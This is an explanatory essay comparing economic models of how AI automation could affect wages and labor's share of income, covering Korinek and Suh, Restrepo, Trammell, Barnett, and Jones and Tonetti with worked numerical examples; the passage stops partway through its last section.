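Korinek and Suh divide work into elementary operations, which makes the objection precise. If a new job is a new combination of old operations, a machine that can do all the old operations can do the new job on the day it appears. In the window model, the automation threshold I would jump with N, and the reinstatement effect would vanish.

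The problem becomes serious only when machines can do nearly everything. Suppose each new task consists of 20 operations picked at random. If machines can do 90% of all operations, they can complete only 12% of new tasks on their own. Most new tasks still need a person, though on average for just two of the 20 operations. If machines can do 99% of all operations, they can complete 82% of new tasks on their own from the start.

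People's share of tasks also depends on how quickly machines learn new ones. When the window model is in balance, that share equals the share of tasks replaced by new ones each year times the number of years before machines learn to do a new one. If new tasks replace 2% of the total each year and machines take 30 years to learn each one, people do 60% of all tasks. If AI cuts the 30 years to three, people's share falls to 6%. New tasks would have to arrive ten times as fast to keep it at 60%.

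Even very capable AI may take some time to automate new tasks. Combining familiar operations in the right order can be a skill in itself, and nobody has records of how to do a job that has just come into existence. People would therefore do new tasks first. But in the model by Farboodi and colleagues, doing these tasks produces the data that machines learn from, so people's advantage is temporary.

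Acemoglu and colleagues accept the objection in the extreme case. They write that a tool letting anyone do anything without expertise, judgment or training would "fully commodify labor," and that people's work would lose some or all of its scarcity value. They still recommend investing in new human tasks, because they expect such a tool to be a long way off and think it foolish to plan as though it were certain to arrive.

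## Korinek and Suh's view: wages collapse if automation outruns capital or reaches every task

Korinek and Suh model what happens as machines get close to doing every task. In their model, people have no new tasks to move into, so wages depend on how many of the existing tasks machines can do and how much capital is available to do them. Wages rise at first as automation spreads and later fall to what a machine earns for the same work. The fall is certain if machines become able to do every task, and it can come earlier if automation outpaces investment.

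The argument is about scarcity, which Korinek (2024) traces through economic history in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*. Before the Industrial Revolution, land limited output, and the population grew until an extra worker produced barely enough to live on. Technology then made land less of a constraint, and machines multiplied faster than people, so labor became the scarce input and average pay rose to about twenty times subsistence. AI systems and robots that could do any human work would end that scarcity, because companies can build more of them.

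### Ranking tasks by the computing they need

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, preferably measured by how much computation a machine needs to perform them. This ranking often differs from how hard tasks feel to people. A computer can add two numbers in a single operation, while a human brain probably needs the equivalent of billions. Walking over uneven ground feels effortless, but a machine needs a great deal of computation to do it.

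At any moment, machines can do every task below a threshold, I, and none above it. Φ is the share of tasks below I. The threshold rises exponentially, in line with trends in computing. Chip performance has doubled about every two years since the 1960s, and in the decade before the paper, the compute that developers used for leading AI systems doubled about every six months. How quickly Φ rises depends on how tasks are spread along the scale.

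Task complexity may have no upper limit. The paper models this case with a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of ever more complex tasks. Each doubling of the threshold then automates the same fraction of the remaining tasks, so the rate of automation is constant, as in the model of Aghion and colleagues, and Φ never reaches 1. If the threshold doubles every six months, an automation rate of 1% a year means each doubling automates only half a percent of the remaining tasks.

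Task complexity may instead be bounded, because the human brain can do only a finite amount of computing. Automation is then complete once the threshold passes the most complex human task. In the paper's version, machines gain the same number of tasks every year until none are left, so the share of remaining tasks automated each year rises from 5% when 20 years remain to 10% when ten remain and 50% when two remain.

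The argument for a bound is persuasive in principle, since nothing a brain does can require unlimited computing. But it doesn't establish when machines will reach the bound. If the bound is far enough away, the economy could behave for many decades as if there were none.

### Where labor stops being scarce

When people do only the tasks that machines cannot, each automated task gets K/Φ units of capital and each human task gets L/(1−Φ) units of labor. The model assumes that a unit of capital does as much in any automated task as a unit of labor. All tasks count equally, so the input that is thinner on the ground earns more. If R is the return on a unit of capital, then:

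w / R = [ (K/Φ) / (L/(1−Φ)) ]^(1/σ)

Labor earns more than capital as long as the ratio in brackets is above 1, which is the same as:

K/L > Φ/(1−Φ)

Once automation goes past this boundary, wages would fall below the return on capital if all workers stayed in the human-only tasks. Some workers move into tasks that machines can also do, which keeps the two returns equal. Output becomes A · (K + L), so another unit of either labor or capital adds A. Wage collapse in the model means that wages equal the return on capital, w = R = A.

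The table shows an economy with ten units of capital, one unit of labor, A = 1 and σ = 0.5.

| Share of automated tasks (Φ) | Output (Y) | Wage (w) | Return on capital (R) | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.03 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 0.25 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 0.59 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 0.98 | 11% |
| 91% (10/11) | 11.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 9% |
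| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 9% |

Early on, the productivity effect of automation is large because plentiful capital takes over tasks that scarce labor used to do. This effect shrinks as capital spreads over more tasks, while the displacement effect grows because displaced workers crowd into fewer remaining tasks. Between 70% and 91% automation, output rises by half and the wage falls by almost four fifths.

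With σ at 0.5, the wage peaks when people's share of tasks is 1/√(1+K/L) and is lowest when that share is 1/(1+K/L). With more capital, both points come at higher levels of automation, and the peak wage is higher. With 100 units of capital per worker, the wage rises to about 30 when machines can do 90% of tasks but is back to 1 when they can do 99%.

The elasticity σ does not appear in the boundary, because a ratio of 1 raised to any power is still 1. This is surprising given that a low σ protects labor in the results of Aghion and colleagues. Korinek and Suh repeat the example with σ at 0.2, which makes tasks much harder to substitute for one another. The wage then peaks higher, at about 6.8, and later, when machines can do 82% of tasks. It still falls to 1 when they can do 91%, a drop of about 85% over nine percentage points of automation.

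The wage eventually returns to its initial level, which is the wage in an economy with no machines, as in Trammell's case of perfect replacement.

The economy may still need people when wages collapse, so low pay would be poor evidence that it could manage without them. At 95% automation, the wage in the example has already collapsed, and almost half of the workers are doing tasks that machines could do. Output would fall by about 4% if those workers stopped working, but it would still fall to zero if everyone did. The loss from everyone stopping drops to 9% only at full automation.

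### The race between automation and investment

The table holds capital fixed, but automation raises the return on capital, which encourages investment and makes labor scarcer again relative to capital. At 90% automation, raising capital from 10 to 100 units lifts the wage from 1.2 to about 30. With unlimited capital, the wage would approach A/(1−Φ)^(1/(1−σ)), which is 100 in this example and 10,000 at 99% automation.

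At full automation, the ceiling drops to 1 because no human-only tasks remain for additional capital to complement, so no amount of saving can keep wages from falling. Korinek and Suh prove this for a very wide range of preferences about saving. They show that the wage always lies between two paths, one in which capital never grows and one in which it adjusts at once to every advance in automation. When machines can do every task, both paths equal A, so the wage does too.

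Before that point, investment can keep wages from falling, but each additional percentage point of automation requires a larger increase in capital. In the example above, capital has to grow by about 5% to keep the wage from falling when automation goes from 80% to 81% of tasks, and by about 12% when it goes from 90% to 91%.

Their Proposition 7 gives the long-run result for the case without a bound on complexity. When machines do almost all tasks, output is close to A · K, and the most that capital can grow in a year is:

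G = (A − ρ − δ) / η

Here ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, δ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year, and η measures how reluctant people are to consume less now to consume more later. The paper sets ρ at 0.04, δ at 0.1, η at 2 and A at 0.5, which makes G 18% a year.

Labor per human task grows at the rate of automation, because the same workforce works on fewer and fewer tasks. Capital per automated task grows at up to 18% a year. If automation runs faster than 18% a year, labor per task catches up with capital per task, and wages collapse to A. A lower threshold, (1−σ) · G, or 9%, determines whether labor keeps a share of income. Below 9%, investors could build machines faster than new uses for them appear, so the pace of automation limits growth. Between 9% and 18%, the supply of capital limits growth.

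| Rate of automation per year | Long-run output growth | Long-run wage growth | Long-run labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | 57% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 29% |
| 9% | 18% | 18% | 0% |
| 12% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| 15% | 18% | 6% | 0% |
| 20% | 18% | none, wage stuck at A | 0% |

In the March 2024 text of their paper, Korinek and Suh mistakenly say that the labor share goes to one when automation is between the two thresholds. The algebra in their appendix gives zero, and the growth rates confirm it, because labor's share must shrink toward zero if output grows at 18% and wages grow at 12%. The correction matters for judging labor's prospects, because wages in this range rise very fast while workers' share of output falls toward zero.

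An automation rate of 1% a year looks safely below these thresholds, but they are sensitive to A, the yearly output of one unit of capital in an economy that machines run alone. Halving A to 0.25 lowers the thresholds from 9% and 18% to 2.75% and 5.5%. Korinek's lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI* suggests thinking about A in terms of how long robots and server farms would take to double themselves. If they reinvested everything they made and lost 10% a year to wear, they would take less than two years when A is 0.5 and almost five years when A is 0.25. Nobody has measured A, since no such economy exists.

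The thresholds also depend on a high saving rate. With the paper's parameters, people invest 56% of output because the return on machines is so high. If they invested 30%, capital could grow by only 5% a year, and the thresholds would be 2.5% and 5%. The limit in Aghion and colleagues' footnote is the lower of these two thresholds. It was 8% in the earlier example, which had less saving, slower depreciation and more productive capital.

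So the proposition's structure is more useful than its percentages. In the later version of the paper, Korinek and Suh's general condition for lasting wage growth is that automation "proceeds sufficiently slowly." How slowly it must proceed depends on how fast an automated economy could build more of itself and how much of its income people would be willing to reinvest.

### Four scenarios

Korinek and Suh also simulate the transition to the long run. The economy starts with machines able to do 61% of tasks, 4.6 units of capital per worker and a labor share of 66%, which together imply a starting wage of 1.40. If wages collapse, the wage falls to 0.5, a drop of about 64%.

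| Scenario | Automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | They grow roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They grow slightly, then collapse before automation is full |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within five years | They collapse after about three years |
| Burst of automation | A large fraction of tasks quickly, then a long tail | They collapse early and start to recover around year 9 |

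With the simulated economy's initial capital, the wage peaks at 58% automation. The economy starts past that peak, so it needs investment just to keep the wage from falling. If automation (Φ) suddenly jumped to 82%, wages would collapse at once. By contrast, the estimates in *Resolving the Automation Paradox* place the United States on the rising side of the curve, which would leave more room for automation before investment was needed to keep wages from falling.

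In both AGI scenarios, wages collapse before machines can do everything because the rate of automation keeps rising. That rate passes 18% a year about five and a half years before full automation, and from then on capital cannot keep up. Output still grows quickly. Its growth rate settles at 18% a year after the collapse in the baseline scenario and takes off sooner in the aggressive one.

The model has only one kind of household, which both works and owns all the capital, so its total income rises even as its wage collapses. Real households own very unequal amounts of capital, so the 64% wage cut would fall in full on people with no savings and hardly affect those with large portfolios.

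The dates in the AGI scenarios come from Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 estimate that AGI might arrive in five to 20 years, so the simulations are illustrations rather than forecasts. The five-year scenario also needs machines that can do physical work. Korinek expects robots able to do any human task to take longer than five years, though a sufficiently capable AI could help design them. According to the lecture, purely cognitive work makes up only 10 to 20% of the economy. Korinek and colleagues still use the simulations as one benchmark for their extreme scenario, in which US output is 32% higher by 2030.

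The burst scenario better fits AI that masters office work well before manual work. Most importantly, wages recover without any new human tasks. Capital accumulates until labor is scarce again, and people earn high wages in the tasks that machines still cannot do.

How long wages take to recover depends on how much is automated at once and how quickly capital grows. Suppose machines suddenly become able to do 95% of tasks and automation then stops. Capital per worker must grow from 4.6 units to 19 before wages rise above A. That takes about eight years if capital grows by 18% a year, but 47 years if it grows by 3%. Recovery within a decade therefore requires the extraordinary growth that the model's other parameters produce.

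### A shortage of chips

In the main model, capital can move freely between tasks, so existing machines can take over newly automated work immediately. In practice, a truck or an oven cannot run a language model, so Korinek and Suh also consider capital that suits only one kind of task, with compute as their leading example.

In the first table's economy, the wage is 4.7 when machines do 70% of tasks. If a breakthrough then makes another 20% of tasks automatable, but only with AI chips that have yet to be built, people at first keep doing those tasks at the same wage. The first chips earn as much as the workers they replace, about 18 times the return on other capital, so all new investment goes into chips.

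The wage falls as chips accumulate, reaching 1.6 when there are two units of chips per worker and people no longer do any of the newly automated tasks. After that, additional chips complement people instead of competing with them. The wage rises to 1.9 by the time chips earn no more than other capital, and returns to 4.7 when the total capital stock reaches about 22 units.

A shortage of compute therefore delays the fall in wages, but it also makes chips so profitable that investors work to end the shortage. Very high returns on AI hardware would be an early sign of this process. In this example, those returns disappear only after wages have passed their lowest point.

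### Automated research

The main scenarios hold A constant, although AI may well speed up the research that raises it. Korinek and Suh add a research sector with its own range of tasks, some of which machines can do. Automation in production yields more capital, some of that capital does research, and the resulting discoveries raise output and lead to still more capital. Growth accelerates without limit once:

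Γ / ( (1−Φ) · (1−θ) ) > 1

The parameter θ measures how past discoveries affect the next one. When it is negative, each discovery makes further ones harder. If θ is −1 and machines can do 61% of production tasks, growth becomes explosive once Γ, the share of research tasks they can do, reaches about 78%. If they can do 90% of production tasks, the threshold falls to 20%.

The wage then rises too, because it never falls below A. If the wage had collapsed from 1.40 to 0.5, A would have to rise 2.8-fold to restore it. That would take about a century if A grew 1% a year, as in the earlier examples, and about ten years if it grew 10% a year.

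Mathematically, output becomes infinite within a finite time, which no real economy could achieve. Korinek and Suh expect resources in fixed supply to limit growth eventually. In a version of the model with such a resource, wages collapse even when some tasks are never automated.

The result also depends on how easily research tasks can substitute for one another. The formula sets σ at 1 for both production and research. If σ were lower in research, a few steps that machines could not do would hold back discovery, however quickly machines did the rest.

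The model's more doubtful assumption is that discoveries, by raising A, increase what an unaided person can produce by the same proportion as what a machine can produce. Acemoglu and Restrepo criticized older models for treating technology this way. Better crop varieties or medicines might raise the output of both people and machines, but better robot hands would raise only the output of machines. If AI research mostly produced inventions of the second kind, total output could grow rapidly while the wages of people competing with machines stayed the same.

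### Unequal skills

The model so far assumes that every worker can do every human task. Korinek and Suh relax this by limiting how complex a task each worker can do. Once the automation threshold passes a worker's limit, machines can do every task that worker can, and the worker's wage equals the cost of using a machine for the same work. The other workers do the remaining tasks, where they now compete with fewer people.

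In the economy with ten units of capital per worker, suppose that machines can do 90% of tasks and have overtaken 80% of workers. By the model's formulas, each overtaken worker earns 0.44 and each of the others earns 16. If all workers could do the remaining tasks, everyone would earn 1.2. The average wage is three times as high in the unequal economy, at about 3.6, but the overtaken workers are much worse off. Total output is also lower, at 8 instead of 11, because so few people can do the work that machines cannot.

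If there is no upper limit to the skill of the most skilled workers, this can go on indefinitely, with a shrinking group earning ever more. Average wages would then be a misleading guide to how most people were faring. If there is a limit, the top group eventually stops being scarce too. The people who trained longest or work fastest would then lose the most, since their skills had earned them the most.

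### Slowing automation down

A government might try to prevent the collapse by slowing automation. Korinek and Suh calculate that, among constant automation rates, wages grow fastest in the long run at the lower threshold, (1−σ) · G, which is 9% a year with their parameters. Wages grow more slowly below that rate because capital lacks enough productive uses, and above it because too much labor is left in the remaining tasks. Stopping automation altogether would eventually stop wage growth, because automation is the only source of technical progress in the main model.

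In the baseline AGI scenario, a government that wanted the highest wages would let automation run at its natural pace until year 14 and then hold it back. Wages would keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing. The lost output would be small at first but would eventually reach almost 100% of what the economy could have produced. Reserving certain jobs for people, such as judge and priest, would also keep labor scarce.

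The size of this cost makes slowing automation hard to defend on purely economic grounds. A government that could tax the owners of machines could in principle let automation continue and pay workers more than they would have earned under the slower policy. The case for slowing automation is stronger in the early years, when the cost is small, and where governments are unlikely to tax machines or share the proceeds. The calculation also assumes a closed economy, whereas a country that limited automation alone would have to compete with others that did not.

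High wages would also make the policy harder to sustain. In the model, computing advances at a fixed pace whatever people earn. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, credits Trammell with the objection that high wages give companies a reason to automate. If companies respond by developing machines for the remaining tasks sooner, automation will speed up just when its slow pace has made labor valuable. Zeira's model has the same feedback, but there the rising cost of machines for the last tasks keeps it from ending human work.

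Korinek and Suh's model has no such rising cost. Once the threshold passes a task, one unit of capital does as much of it as one worker, however much computing it takes. A real company would have to pay for that computing, so if a task needed enough of it, hiring a person could remain cheaper long after automation became technically possible. The wage for that task could rise as high as the cost of having a machine do it.

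## Restrepo's view: wages survive but are capped by the cost of compute

Restrepo's model includes the computing costs that Korinek and Suh leave out. AI can eventually do all work in this model too, but some work takes far more compute than other work. People can earn up to the cost of the compute needed to replace them.

The model assumes that AGI arrives, which for Restrepo means that people know how to turn compute into every kind of valuable work. Each task then has a finite compute requirement, c, the amount of compute needed to do as much of the task as one worker. The model also assumes that the total amount of compute, Q, is limited at any moment but grows without bound. Q takes the place of K in the earlier models, and it includes the energy that AI systems need for physical work.

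Restrepo's argument also covers jobs that depend on human warmth. A human therapist may have empathy that software lacks, but he thinks enough compute could make up for it, for instance by simulating a team of the world's best therapists who know the patient perfectly and never tire. If that would be extremely expensive, his argument still holds, with a very high c. In *Discussion*, their published comments on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that this works for athletes, because spectators pay to see them struggle. They add that the objection may not matter much, because AI only has to do enough kinds of work for output to keep growing.

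### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of one more unit of it. Possible examples are producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, maintaining infrastructure, logistics, science and national security. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while the amount of that work and the value of one more unit both stay bounded. Examples include crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support, the work of judges and academic economics. People might value all of these highly without regarding a reduced supply as a crisis.

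A small example shows how work can be supplementary. Suppose an economy produces energy, E, and live music, M, and total output is:

Y = E + E·M / (E + M)

If the number of concerts stays at 1 while energy grows, output grows without limit, but one more concert never adds more than 1 to output. Music is therefore supplementary. Energy is a bottleneck because output can never exceed twice the amount of energy.

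The common formula used so far cannot represent supplementary work. When σ is below 1, output hits a ceiling unless every task grows. When σ is 1 or more, output can grow while one task stays fixed, but the value of another unit of that task rises forever, so the task is still a bottleneck. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast with Fradkin, Benzell equates supplementary work with σ above 1, which overlooks the second half of the definition. Supplementary work must be much more dispensable than σ above 1 implies.

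### Why AI ends up doing all bottleneck work

Output in the model grows without limit because compute can do every task and its supply keeps growing. If only people did some bottleneck task, the number of people would limit how much of it got done. The value of one more unit would then rise until it exceeded the value of the compute needed to produce it, and somebody would automate the task. The value of supplementary work may never rise that far, so some of it may never be automated.

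This seems to contradict the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used to explain why countries gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* uses this principle to argue that people might always have well-paid work, however good AI gets. One would expect AI to specialize in some tasks and people in others.

Restrepo's slides, *We Won't Be Missed*, illustrate this with an example about bread and wine. To add numbers, suppose a worker can make one loaf or one bottle an hour, while AI needs one unit of compute for a loaf and ten for a bottle. People have a comparative advantage in wine, so at first they make all the wine and AI bakes all the bread. As compute grows, bread becomes plentiful and wine gets more expensive relative to bread. Once a bottle sells for more than ten loaves, it becomes profitable to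 have AI make wine too. From then on, the price of a bottle stays at ten loaves, and so does a winemaker's hourly pay, no matter how much compute there is.

Ricardo's theory allows for this, because a country much larger than its trading partner can end up making both goods, and its costs then set the prices. People still specialize in wine and earn ten times what they would earn by baking. Comparative advantage explains which work they do, but it does not make their pay keep rising.

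### What people earn

Once AI does all the bottleneck work, people and compute no longer multiply each other's output. If all work is a bottleneck, their contributions simply add up:

Y = A · (Q + c₁L₁ + c₂L₂ + …)

Here L₁ is the number of workers with a particular skill, c₁ is the compute it would take to replace one of them in the most compute-hungry task they can do, and A is the output that one unit of compute produces. A worker who does a task frees c units of compute for use elsewhere, so employing that worker is as good as owning c more units of compute. The wage is therefore:

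w = A · c

Korinek and Suh's formula for full automation, A · (K + L), is the special case in which c is 1 for everyone.

If a unit of compute rents for $2 an hour, a person whose work would take 30 units to replicate earns $60 an hour, and one whose work would take three earns $6. Since the tasks that take machines the most computation are often ones that people find easy, a gardener might earn more than an accountant.

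Wages can hold steady as AI becomes more efficient. If better software halved the compute needed for every task, each unit of compute would produce twice as much, and wages would stay the same. Wages fall when AI improves faster at workers' own tasks than at other tasks.

Workers in supplementary jobs can earn less than the cap. In the economy with energy and music, suppose a unit of energy takes one unit of compute and a concert takes three. One more concert adds at most 1 to output, while the compute needed for it would add 3 if used to produce energy. So nobody automates music, and the musicians keep their jobs at a wage of about 1. If their wage rose to 3, AI would start giving concerts. Restrepo concludes that supplementary work can offer stable jobs but not growing wages. He also mentions the "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work is supplementary. Lichtenberg (2026), in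 *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, presents this possibility as the paper's finding, but the model doesn't determine how much of today's work is supplementary.

Labor's share of income goes to zero in either case. If all workers together are worth 100 units of compute, they receive half of all income when there are 100 units of actual compute and 1% when there are 9,900. The withdrawal loss now equals the labor share, because output falls only by what the workers were adding. In the common formula, the loss could be far larger than the labor share.

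In the model so far, output grows only as fast as compute. Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does research. Technology then eventually grows at the growth rate of compute divided by β, which measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and compute grows by 20% a year, technology grows by 20% and output by about 40%. The explosion that Korinek and Suh describe does not occur, because compute growth is fixed in advance and does not respond to the new wealth.

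Wages also rise in this version. Technology multiplies everything the economy produces, including workers' contribution, so by the paper's formula wages in the example would grow by 20% a year while the labor share went to zero. The cap on wages stays constant only if technology does. This wage growth depends on the same doubtful assumption as in the previous section, that discoveries help people as much as they help machines.

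### Gradual and sudden transitions

How wages get to their final level depends on whether compute or know-how is scarcer along the way.

In a compute-limited transition, people already know how to automate a task but have more valuable uses for the compute. For each group of workers, AI first takes over the tasks that need the least compute. As it does, the group's pay slowly falls and its workers gradually move to their remaining tasks. Their pay then rises again as compute grows. AI takes over their last task only after their wage has reached the cost of the compute that would replace them. No group's wage changes abruptly, and the total wage bill rises throughout.

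In an algorithm-limited transition, there is plenty of compute, and AI takes over each task as soon as somebody works out how to automate it. The pay of the people who did the task can jump up or down, depending on how much money the automation saves. When AI takes over their last task, their pay always drops, because they immediately lose the premium they earned while employers had no other way to get essential work done.

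A model by Trammell helps to show how large these changes could be. In it, firms can use capital either as equipment for workers or as robots that replace workers perfectly. Suppose that capital earns a third of income and that each worker uses $150,000 of equipment when robots first become possible. The model then implies the following:

| Capital needed for a robot that replaces one worker | Final wage compared with the initial wage | Path of the wage |
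|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 46% | Sudden fall |
| $100,000 | 69% | Sudden fall |
| $300,000 | 100% | No change |
| $2.4 million | 200% | Gradual rise, then constant |

In the last row, nobody builds robots at first because more equipment is a better investment. The wage rises as equipment accumulates, and robots become worth building when each worker has eight times as much equipment as before. Full automation can therefore leave wages higher or lower, depending on how much it costs to build a substitute for a person.

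Lichtenberg thinks the present looks more like the algorithm-limited case and points out that electricians and other workers on data-center projects earn about 32% more than construction workers elsewhere. That is weak evidence, because any building boom would raise the pay of scarce tradespeople. There is also reason to expect a smoother path. Restrepo calculates that an efficient economy would initially give research priority in the use of compute, and notes in a set of slides that demand from such uses could keep AI out of the rest of the economy for some time.

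Thompson and colleagues expect automation to depend on better algorithms for some tasks and cheaper compute for others. They cite an estimate that people will remain cheaper for decades in some work that computer vision can already do, even if the cost of automating it halves every year. They also question whether compute will keep growing as the model requires. The price of microprocessors of a given quality fell by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Chips designed for parallel computing, including those used for AI, have kept improving for longer, though Thompson and colleagues think they face the same physical limits. If compute stopped getting cheaper, people might still do much of the economy's work in the long run.

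### Could workers always go back to the old way?

Restrepo argues that AGI cannot make workers as a group poorer than they were before it, though particular groups can still lose. Suppose the average wage was $100 a day before AGI and $80 afterwards. A firm could hire a cross-section of the workforce for $80 each, have them work exactly as people used to, and sell $100 of output per worker. Other firms would copy it, and competition for workers would push the average wage back up to $100. Restrepo calls such an arrangement a "no-AGI zone." The option to create one is enough to keep the average wage from falling below its old level, even if nobody does.

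This result is compatible with the wage collapse in the previous section, because Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy that has no compute. In Korinek and Suh's model, that corresponds to an economy without machines, where the wage is 0.5 in their simulations. Earlier machines raised the wage to 1.40, and full automation brings it back to 0.5, which is exactly the floor that Restrepo derives.

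After full automation, renting the old machines would cost more than workers in the zone could produce with them. In the simulated economy, each worker starts with 4.6 units of capital and produces about 2.1. Each unit of capital earns 0.16 at that point but can earn 0.5 elsewhere after full automation, so renting 4.6 units would then cost 2.3. Firms in the zone could use fewer machines, but by the model's formulas the most they could pay each worker is still 0.5. Workers who owned 4.6 units of capital would be better off than before, with a total income of 2.8, because they could rent their machines to the automated economy.

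Thompson and colleagues raise the same problem when they write that it is unclear whether workers would gain from a transition that starts with today's partial automation. The wage level after such a transition is also very uncertain. Trammell objects that Korinek and Suh have no particular justification for how they extend today's production formula to full automation, and that other extensions would give arbitrarily different wages.

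An older proof does cover economies that already have machines. Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, show that better technology raises the average wage if markets are competitive, doubling all inputs doubles output, the interest rate stays constant, and machines do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Under these conditions, workers could always afford to rent the old machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, full automation violates the interest rate condition because the return on capital rises and never falls back. Whether workers gain compared with today therefore depends a good deal on whether investors eventually build enough machines to bring the cost of using one back to normal.

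### Land, energy and wages below subsistence

People in a no-AGI zone would also need land, energy and raw materials. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if these are scarce, because the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for them. For this reason, Benzell calls it naive to think that people can always break away. That idea assumes there will always be a forest where anyone can cut wood and make a tool, but AI systems might have used up the wood. Benzell still sees about a 70% chance that real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today.

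In Korinek and Suh's Proposition 10, a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, receives a constant share of income. As machines multiply, each has less of the resource, so the return on machines falls. Investors stop adding machines when the return reaches the lowest level they will accept, ρ + δ, which is 0.14 with the paper's parameters. By then workers are interchangeable with machines, so the wage is 0.14 too. The wage reaches this level even if a few tasks always remain human, because automation continues after investment has stopped. In a simulation where the resource receives 10% of income and automation proceeds at its traditional pace, wages peak after about ten years and collapse after 25.

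The table applies their formula to a fully automated economy with A = 0.5 and one unit of the resource for each worker.

| Machines per worker | Wage | Income from the resource, per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 999 | 0.23 | 25 |
| 99,999 | 0.14 | about 1,600 |

The wage is now lower than in an economy without machines, which could not happen if compute and labor were the only scarce inputs. But it falls slowly, by only about a fifth when the total number of machines and workers increases tenfold. Trammell makes a similar point about the real economy, where natural resources receive a small share of income, so crowding should have a weak effect as long as the economy doesn't change too much. If resources were harder to replace than this formula assumes, their share would grow as machines multiplied, and wages would fall faster.

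Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that the cap could be less than people need to survive. When farmland limited output before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below subsistence, because workers who could not buy food died and the survivors became scarcer. AI workers would remove this floor. Their owners would keep adding them as long as each one earned enough to cover its energy and hardware, which could cost far less than keeping a person alive. They would also compete with farms for land, making food more expensive. Comparative advantage would not prevent wages from falling this far, because it guarantees only that people gain something from trade, which may be too little to live on.

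New technology can delay this process for a long time by making each worker more productive. Barnett thinks it probably will for many years after AGI, but not forever. Even 1% annual productivity growth would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Barnett guesses that there is a one-in-three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within a century. He doesn't calculate these odds in the essay. The table suggests that land and minerals alone would rarely push wages that low within 20 years, so the 20-year forecast must depend mostly on another mechanism in the essay, a temporary shortage of ordinary capital. The world can double its supply of computer hardware in a few years, but doubling the American rail network would take far longer. If AI workers multiplied much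 faster than the railways, factories and other capital they needed, the value of any one worker could drop quickly.

Restrepo has two replies to the problem of fixed resources. The first is that AGI would also help expand the supply of energy and usable land. Thompson and colleagues argue that the paper's results can be recovered only if AI can replace materials, space and energy as well as labor. Restrepo's second reply is that the total of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would still rise, even if AI did nothing to expand the supply of those resources. In the table, for example, the wage with 999 machines per worker is half of what it was without machines, but the two kinds of income together are about 50 times as large.

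Restrepo writes that "we own these other factors just as we own labor." That is true of humanity as a whole, but many people own no land, while everyone is born with the ability to work. Caselli and Manning considered a rare mineral needed for making robots and concluded that the gains might go to its owners instead of to workers. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become vastly better off even as wages collapse, because wages are only one source of income. People with no investments, land or compute would depend on what others gave them.

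## The weak-link view: the last human tasks hold everything back

Restrepo starts from a world in which AI can do all valuable work. Jones and Tonetti study how long the economy might take to get there. They estimate how much automation has contributed to US growth since 1950, then simulate the same process into the future. Simulated growth speeds up only gradually, because people get better at their tasks much more slowly than machines do, and output depends on both.

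### How automation raises productivity

Their model uses the common formula with σ at 0.3. Machines and people each have their own productivity in every task, and firms use whichever does the task more cheaply. A firm switches to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first. Every machine therefore starts out as what Acemoglu and Restrepo call a so-so technology, but it saves more as it improves. If machines get 4% better at a task each year and people get 0.5% better, then after 20 years the machine does the task for about half of what a person would cost, assuming wages and machine rents stay the same.

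Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the amounts of capital and labor cannot explain. In the model, its annual growth equals:

people's improvement + other progress + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

"Improvement" here means growth in what a person or a machine can do in a given task. TFP in US private business grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023, and capital received an average of 35% of income. To find how much machines contributed, Jones and Tonetti calculate how much labor's productivity rose because the same workforce concentrated on fewer tasks. With σ at 0.3, automation at 1.7% a year adds 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4% a year, to labor's productivity. Labor's productivity, adjusted for changes in its share of income, grew by only 2.3%. That leaves about −0.1% for people's improvement and other progress combined, so better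 machines must account for all of TFP growth. Dividing by capital's share shows that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

People have hardly improved since 1950, apart from the gains from better education, which official statistics count separately. Jones and Tonetti doubt that today's college graduates could invert a matrix without a computer much better than graduates in 1950 could.

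The 3.6 points are a lower bound only if the tasks that machines take over use at least as much labor, on average, as the other tasks that people still do. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox: work that people find hard is often easy for machines, and vice versa. When tasks are complements, people spend more of their time on the ones they do slowly, so machines tend to take over the labor-intensive tasks first. The assumption is reasonable for threshing grain, but the estimate depends heavily on it. If newly automated tasks used only half as much labor as the average remaining task, the gap would be about 0.1 points under the model's formulas, instead of 3.6.

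### Counting automated tasks with ChatGPT

Official statistics do not record what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti measured it in a way they call "heroic." They considered hiring research assistants to review the literature, but instead used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes reports.

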